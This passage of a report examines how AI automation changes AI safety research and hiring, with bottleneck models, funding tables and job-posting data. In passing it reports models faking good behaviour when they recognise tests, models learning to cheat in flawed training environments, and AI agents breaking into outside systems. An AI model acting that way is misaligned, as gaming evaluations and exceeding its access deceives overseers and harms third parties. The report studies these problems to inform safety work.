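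The commenter answered that people can check an error an AI reports, but not its assurance that nothing is missing. This is a serious problem for safety tests, where the assumption that matters is often one nobody noticed. Carlsmith thought the problem would arise in other sciences too, which gives companies a commercial reason to work on it. That makes progress more likely. However, a drug company can often discover a missed assumption in a trial, and a safety team may not get such a trial before a model's release.

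Another commenter argued that capabilities research has an objective external measure that alignment lacks. Even if capabilities benchmarks mislead, developers can eventually look at AI revenue or the economy's output of chips and electricity. Alignment depends on human judgment, which may be wrong. An alignment failure might also be permanent, whereas capabilities researchers can recover and try again. The commenter concluded that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

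Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible and said that norms and laws to slow capabilities research may be needed. Revenue is too crude a measure to help a researcher choose the next experiment, but it can show that years of research have led nowhere. Counting accidents is the nearest equivalent in safety, and it misses every failure that hasn't yet caused visible harm.

### If capabilities research speeds up more

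Lermen (2026) predicts in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research, for three reasons. Capabilities research has benchmarks that agents can optimize against, while honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define and score. Alignment tests are also less trustworthy because a model may recognize them and fake good behavior, but it can't fake the ability to solve a hard problem. Finally, alignment raises conceptual questions, such as what an AI should do when the people it answers to disagree.

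Lermen cites figures for Mythos Preview that already show the problem with tests. The model mentioned being tested in about 1 percent of audit transcripts, but probes of its internal activity detected awareness of being tested in 29 percent, so researchers who read only its words would have missed most of these cases.

The asymmetry is only partial. Lermen acknowledges that some parts of alignment research have benchmarks, and capabilities researchers also have to choose directions without a score. His prediction seems much stronger for judging whether a model is safe than for reducing a fault people already know how to measure.

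The bottleneck model can show what the asymmetry would mean for human researchers. Suppose a capabilities team and a safety team each have 100 people, 9,900 units of AI labor and a σ of 0.5, as in the earlier example, but AI can do 99 percent of the tasks in capabilities research and only 80 percent in safety research. These shares are invented.

| | Capabilities team | Safety team |
|---|---|---|
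| Output compared with 100 people and no AI | 100 times | 22 times |
| Output added by one more researcher | 1 | 18.5 |
| Researchers needed for an output of 10,000 | 100 | about 1,130 |

Another researcher is worth far more to the safety team because its research has fallen behind. But the team would need more than eleven times as many researchers to catch up, and a small field probably can't grow that much quickly. Slowing capabilities research, or finding ways to check safety work automatically, might help more than hiring.

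### Will AI acquire research taste?

Researchers often call the ability that remains with people "taste". *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* defines it as "the set of intuitions and good judgment guiding a researcher's decisions". People at Anthropic have argued that AI will soon have it too. The company describes taste as a human advantage "for now" and suggests that it may be just another capability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as it did the ability to explain jokes.

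Anthropic tested its models on 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour during an investigation. The models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A Claude model that knew how the session had turned out then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It preferred the proposals of Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 percent of the time. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice could have been better, so these results don't show that the models had better judgment than the researchers overall. The improvement over five months is more informative, although the judge was also a Claude model.

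In autumn 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark brought forward his forecast for AI that can fully improve itself, from 2028 to 2027, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). He cited mathematical results that looked creative and TasteVal, a test of experimental judgment by P-Zero Research that compares AI with 24 experts on eight AI development tasks, such as preparing training data. Scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about one-thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. However, the test covers designing experiments and interpreting results, not choosing the problem.

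*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found the same gap in political science. It compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Together with *TASTE*, this suggests that AI's judgment within a project has improved much faster than its judgment about which project to do.

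The dispute therefore depends largely on whether taste learned on checkable problems carries over to uncheckable ones. The *TASTE* creator who answered readers on LessWrong expects models to become much better at checkable problems by default, because developers can train them on clear scores. The creator is uncertain about the transfer, and thinks models would probably be much stronger already if training on one hard-to-check benchmark transferred well to others. Africa has doubts too. He suggests that taste may be "quite searchable", so that AI could replace a researcher's intuition by trying many directions. But a search needs some way to recognize the best result, and the hardest safety questions lack one.

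Fast progress alone won't settle which safety tasks stay human. According to thezvi in *AI #193*, Anthropic warned prospective investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A company could reach that point with people still choosing all the problems. Anthropic argues that AI would keep speeding up its research even if Claude never acquired good research taste, because each person would steer much more work.

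If Claude does acquire it, researchers will complement AI only for a while, and their value will rise and then fall, as in the bottleneck models. The length of that phase matters a good deal to a team that is hiring. A new researcher who needs six months to become useful gives the team 12 useful months if AI takes over the remaining judgment after 18 months, and 54 if it takes over after five years. Africa's advice to hire people who already have good taste makes sense in both cases, but training beginners for several years makes sense only in the second, unless the aim is to insure against AI progress stalling.

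### The same boundary in social science

Yongjun Zhang, a sociologist, arrived at a similar division outside AI alignment. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) classifies tasks by whether explicit rules can describe them and how much unwritten knowledge they need, such as a sense of which debates in a field are still open. The paper draws on scholar-skill, a set of 26 research tools for Claude Code that Zhang built and used in preparing the paper.

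Zhang describes four types of task. Execution, such as running regressions, is the easiest to hand over to AI. Communication, such as drafting a paper, is riskier because the text can look good while containing errors that only an expert would notice. In planning, AI can offer research designs, but a person should choose among them. Formulation, which includes finding new questions and theories, stays with people.

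| | Africa | Carlsmith | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest to automate | Specified execution | Improving a number | Execution |
| In between | Open-ended technical work | Empirical science | Communication and planning |
| Hardest | Formalization and strategy | Conceptual research | Formulation |

The three agree that AI will first take over work with a clear goal and a checkable result, and only later the choice of what to study. Zhang adds that the boundary between human and AI work is "cognitive, not sequential", meaning that every stage of research includes some of each. The researcher in the 100-hour project could therefore delegate some of the 20 hours of planning, such as the literature search.

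Carlsmith and Zhang would disagree about automating work that requires an original idea but is easy to test. Carlsmith considers such work relatively promising to automate because it is easy to test. Zhang argues that AI recombines existing theories and can't create a new one. His example is Mark Granovetter's "strength of weak ties", which he says nobody could have derived from the earlier literature on networks. The recent results in mathematics support Carlsmith's criterion, but they provide little evidence about theories in sociology, which are much harder to check than proofs.

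Zhang also gives a reason to doubt Africa's funding advice. Much like Fourie, he argues that people can't reliably verify work they have never learned to do, so he wants researchers to keep practicing the tasks they delegate. The claim is probably too strong as a general rule, since an editor can spot a bad novel without having written one. But it is plausible for subtle errors in experiment code, and a team could act on it with little effort by having its researchers occasionally run experiments themselves.

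All these forecasts come from people whose own work is at stake. Africa calls strategic judgment his team's "core function" and expects AI to take it over last. Zhang, a social scientist, thinks theory will remain with scholars and lists "Never" as the time to delegate "field judgment". Carlsmith's essays are themselves largely conceptual research. Lermen is a safety researcher who argues that safety research is especially hard to automate. Anthropic and Clark have the opposite interest, because the company sells the AI that would acquire taste. These interests don't make the forecasts wrong, and people who do a job often know best what it requires, but they may also mistake what they find difficult or enjoyable for what will be difficult for AI. Africa dated most of his forecasts, so by September 2027 it should be possible to see whether he was right about formalization.

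## Hiring, funding and legal demand for safety researchers

Funders have multiplied their spending on AI safety since 2024, while AI agents have made much of the research cheaper. The number of researchers seems to have grown more slowly, although the published counts are rough. Most of the growth in spending probably comes from greater concern about AI and would have happened even if research had stayed expensive.

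### How many people do safety research

The most detailed count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. A 2022 edition gave figures of 300 and 100. The technical estimate covers 67 active organizations. For each one, the compiler made an intuitive guess after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

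A doubling in three years is growth of 26 percent a year, but part of that increase comes from adding organizations that the 2022 edition left out. The trend fitted to the new data is 21 percent a year, but the compiler gave every organization its present size from its founding year onward. A team that grew from 2 people to 40 counts as 40 throughout, so the trend reflects new organizations and excludes hiring by existing ones.

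The count is probably too low as well. A reader noticed that the new edition also raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher, since the compiler keeps finding people who have long been in the field. The compiler replied that the change of method explains part of the revision.

The largest gap in the data on safety staffing is at the AI laboratories. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 Bloomberg column carried by Mint, reports a count by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. The count includes fellows on temporary contracts and people with vague job titles, but it will also have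 missed some staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low but declined to provide their own figures.

Neither count can show how agents have affected employment. The field count ends in 2025, before agents could do most of a project's coding, and Glass.ai's count covers only a single date.

### Philanthropic money

The figures for grants are much better. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects them from public information and gives a best guess where a funder publishes none.

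| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Eight others | $32 million | $238 million |
| Total | $0.57 billion | $1.85 billion |

The totals are sums of Manifund's figures and overstate the growth somewhat, because some funders give money to others on the list and two of the eight smaller ones have no figure for 2025. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November 2026. Still, the increase is very large for a field that, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, spent about $9 million in 2017.

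The $1.85 billion can't all have gone to hiring researchers. At the earlier examples' $300,000 a year per researcher, it would employ about 6,200 people for a year, more than five times the 1,100 in the 2025 count. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains part of the gap. The funder's grants often cover several years, such as more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. It also encourages the organizations it supports to budget more for computing power and competitive salaries.

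Higher salaries can attract people into safety research, but they can also just move existing researchers between employers. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at up to $555,000 a year in base pay and hired someone from an AI safety team at Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). That hire did not add a safety specialist to the field.

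With a fixed budget, the funder in the earlier example kept only 6.7 of its ten researchers. If it instead triples its budget from $3 million to $9 million, it can buy 2,000 projects at $4,500 each and employ 20 researchers. Without AI, the same $9 million would have bought 600 projects at $15,000 each and employed 30 researchers. The doubling of staff looks like a hiring boom, even though there are ten fewer jobs than there would have been without AI.

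Grant records don't yet show a move toward many cheap projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 88 grants worth $34.3 million in 2025 and 115 worth $63.1 million in its main 2026 round, so the average grant grew by about 40 percent. But one grant can pay for many projects, and a team with a larger grant may be completing far more of them.

### Laboratories

Laboratories don't publish what they spend on safety, and their promises are an unreliable guide to that spending. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team, but it dissolved the team within a year, according to Mint.

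According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Anthropic disclosed the transfer on August 31, after its models had broken into outside systems, but the effort had begun in early April. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, because its new model was an attractive target for thieves and its staff were running far more agents.

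The transfer involved more people than Anthropic's entire safety staff, which Glass.ai counted at 119. But it was temporary, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. It also created little demand for people who design safety experiments. A company that can reassign 150 engineers within weeks doesn't need to hire 150 more each time a risk grows, so its demand for safety work can rise sharply without appearing in job advertisements.

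The same account gives an example of AI development creating work for human reviewers. Anthropic trains its models partly in simulated tasks, called environments, where a flaw can teach a model to cheat. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and cheating and faults began to outpace repairs. Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use.

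More reviewers would have helped at that point, but Anthropic mainly responded by rebuilding the review process and having owners fix their environments during the freeze. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A laboratory in this position needs careful reviewers, and adding hurried ones might do little good.

Incidents also create safety jobs that involve no research. OpenAI advertised several roles for explaining its safety work to the public after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*. A count of job titles containing the word "safety" would include some of these.

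### Government institutes

A government institute usually has a budget set in advance and a list of systems to test that grows as companies release more models. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, published 215 of the 386 public-sector postings in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of advertisements from March 2023 to March 2026. Research skills appear in 54 percent of the institute's postings, policy skills in 39 percent and software engineering in 33 percent.

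An institute with more systems to test won't necessarily employ more testers. The next table shows an original calculation for an institute with the $3 million budget from the funder example. AI work costs $1,500 per system, and people spend 20 hours on each system if the institute can afford it.

| Systems to test | Human hours per system | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 2 |
| 667 | 20 | 6.7 |
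| 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

Employment rises until the budget runs out. After that, each new system adds $1,500 of AI costs, which the institute can pay only by cutting human hours. A real institute would skip some systems before it cut all its staff, but a growing workload can still reduce human employment if the budget doesn't grow too.

Outside money can relax the limit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the institute's Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of more than £27 million, according to Manifund. Their money helps pay for research, but it also makes a public institute's research program partly dependent on companies whose models it tests.

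### Demand created by law

A law can create demand for safety work even if no funder is worried about AI. Its effect on employment depends on whether it requires people to do the work, requires an outside party to be involved, or requires only a result.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. This is the most direct source of demand for outside evaluators, because an audit needs someone other than the team that did the work. But the annual schedule doesn't fix how many hours each audit takes. If ten developers each need an audit of 1,000 human hours, the work employs five people full-time, or only one if AI agents do 80 percent of it.

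California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry can affect who is allowed to sell audits, but it doesn't by itself require any company to buy one. Strict entry requirements would keep newcomers out and protect the pay of registered auditors.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state. They can use any mix of people and AI to do this. The act also creates a state office to oversee the developers, and that office will need staff.

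The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't specify how many people should do this. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. Its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice goes further and commits its signatories to use outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

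None of these laws is likely to employ many people directly, because few companies build frontier models and one audit may satisfy several governments. A requirement that people read agents' transcripts themselves would employ far more people, as the earlier calculation for Anthropic's monitoring suggests.

### From execution to judgment?

Job advertisements might show whether employers now want different people. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours listed an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). It lists only jobs it thinks can help reduce the largest risks, and it became better at finding them, so the figures overstate the growth in the number of such jobs.

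The later analysis of 3,654 postings uses the same job board. If it counts the same kind of job, subtracting the postings from the earlier months leaves roughly 120 a month for 2025 and early 2026, about 15 percent more than in 2024. Postings therefore appear to have grown much more slowly than Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety, which doubled in 2025, though one posting can be for several jobs and many jobs are never advertised.

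Research appears in 37 percent of AI laboratories' 645 job postings, behind information security at 49 percent and software engineering at 39 percent. The analysis doesn't break these figures down by year, so it can't show whether the mix has changed.

Recent job advertisements favor senior people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 open roles at eight safety organizations on June 17, 2026. It classed 46 percent as senior by title and only 6 percent as open to early-career applicants. In early 2025, by contrast, 80,000 Hours reported that most of its postings were for junior or mid-career professionals and that these postings had grown the most.

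Much of this apparent rapid shift toward seniority comes from differing definitions. 80,000 Hours calls someone with one to four years of experience junior, while the snapshot counts a role as open to early-career applicants only if it requires two years of experience or less or has a title such as "intern". Among the 11 roles in the snapshot that listed a minimum, the median was four years, which 80,000 Hours would still call junior. The snapshot's senior titles also include chief of staff and director, jobs that may have little to do with judging research.

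Interviews give better evidence of what employers want, though not of how many people they hire. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), based on 31 interviews, found that large laboratories wanted experienced people to work through a backlog of experiments. MATS Research, which runs a training program for safety researchers, did 23 more interviews in late 2025 and found that technical organizations still strongly preferred people who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. Most expected that within two years, people who start new lines of research would become more valuable as AI took over routine experiments. They also expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years.

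The MATS interviews therefore support the expectation behind Africa's advice to stop hiring people mainly for specified work, but employers were not yet following that advice at the time. Agents have improved a lot since then, so employers could be following it now.

AI may not be the main reason employers prefer senior people. MATS found that organizations lacked experienced researchers to supervise juniors, a shortage that would occur in any young field that grew quickly. AI adds to the problem because junior engineers often accept poor AI-written code that senior ones would reject. Experience seems to matter less outside technical research. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports that several leaders of safety organizations considered one to three years of relevant experience and a short course or fellowship sufficient.

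Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that it was hiring aggressively and that staff time was the main limit on its impact. But according to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles by mid-October, although people could still express interest. MATS's job advertisement *Recruiting Lead* (2026) describes more concrete plans to double its team and fill more than 40 roles a year. This suggests that MATS, which trains researchers, doesn't expect demand for them to disappear soon.

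### Lower cost or greater concern

Coefficient Giving says it is spending more because it believes transformative AI may arrive within a few years and wants organizations to be ready for new donors. It doesn't list cheaper research as a reason, and it mentions agentic coding only as a sign that powerful AI is close. Better agents can therefore raise spending by making funders more worried as well as by making research cheaper, so a rise in spending soon after agents improved fits both explanations.

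Comparing AI safety with biosecurity is more informative about why funding grew than looking at dates. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion or more in 2026, about six times the 2024 level. Its spending on biosecurity rose from $30 million to $65 million and then to more than $150 million by September 2026, already five times the 2024 level. AI has probably lowered the cost of biosecurity research much less than that of AI safety research, because agents can't do physical laboratory work and AI advice helped novices with it only modestly in the trial described earlier. Since spending on both fields grew by similar factors, most of the growth in AI safety funding probably has a cause other than cheaper research. The comparison is imperfect because AI has also made funders more worried about biological weapons.

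AI safety funding seems to come mostly from people who were already concerned about AI risk. *AI safety funder bulletin*, Manifund's post about its figures, notes that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a sharp rise in public attention to AI risk in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest. Coefficient Giving had already committed $352 million the month before.

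Separating the two causes properly would require funders to publish how much of each grant goes to salaries, AI and computing power, and how many projects it pays for. Researchers could then compare types of safety work whose costs AI has reduced by different amounts. Suppose spending on policy research doubles while its cost stays the same, and spending on empirical projects triples while their cost falls by 70 percent. If concern raised spending on both equally, lower costs increased spending on empirical projects by a further 50 percent. That implies a price elasticity of about 1.34, the break-even value in the earlier example, so cheaper research would have left the number of jobs unchanged.

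A funder could also run an experiment by giving a random half of its grantees free AI agents and computing credits, then comparing how many researchers each group employed a year later. Both groups would be equally worried about AI, so any difference in hiring would come from the cheaper research. Laboratories could provide similar evidence if they published each year how many safety staff they had in each role, how many models they released and how much they spent on agents.
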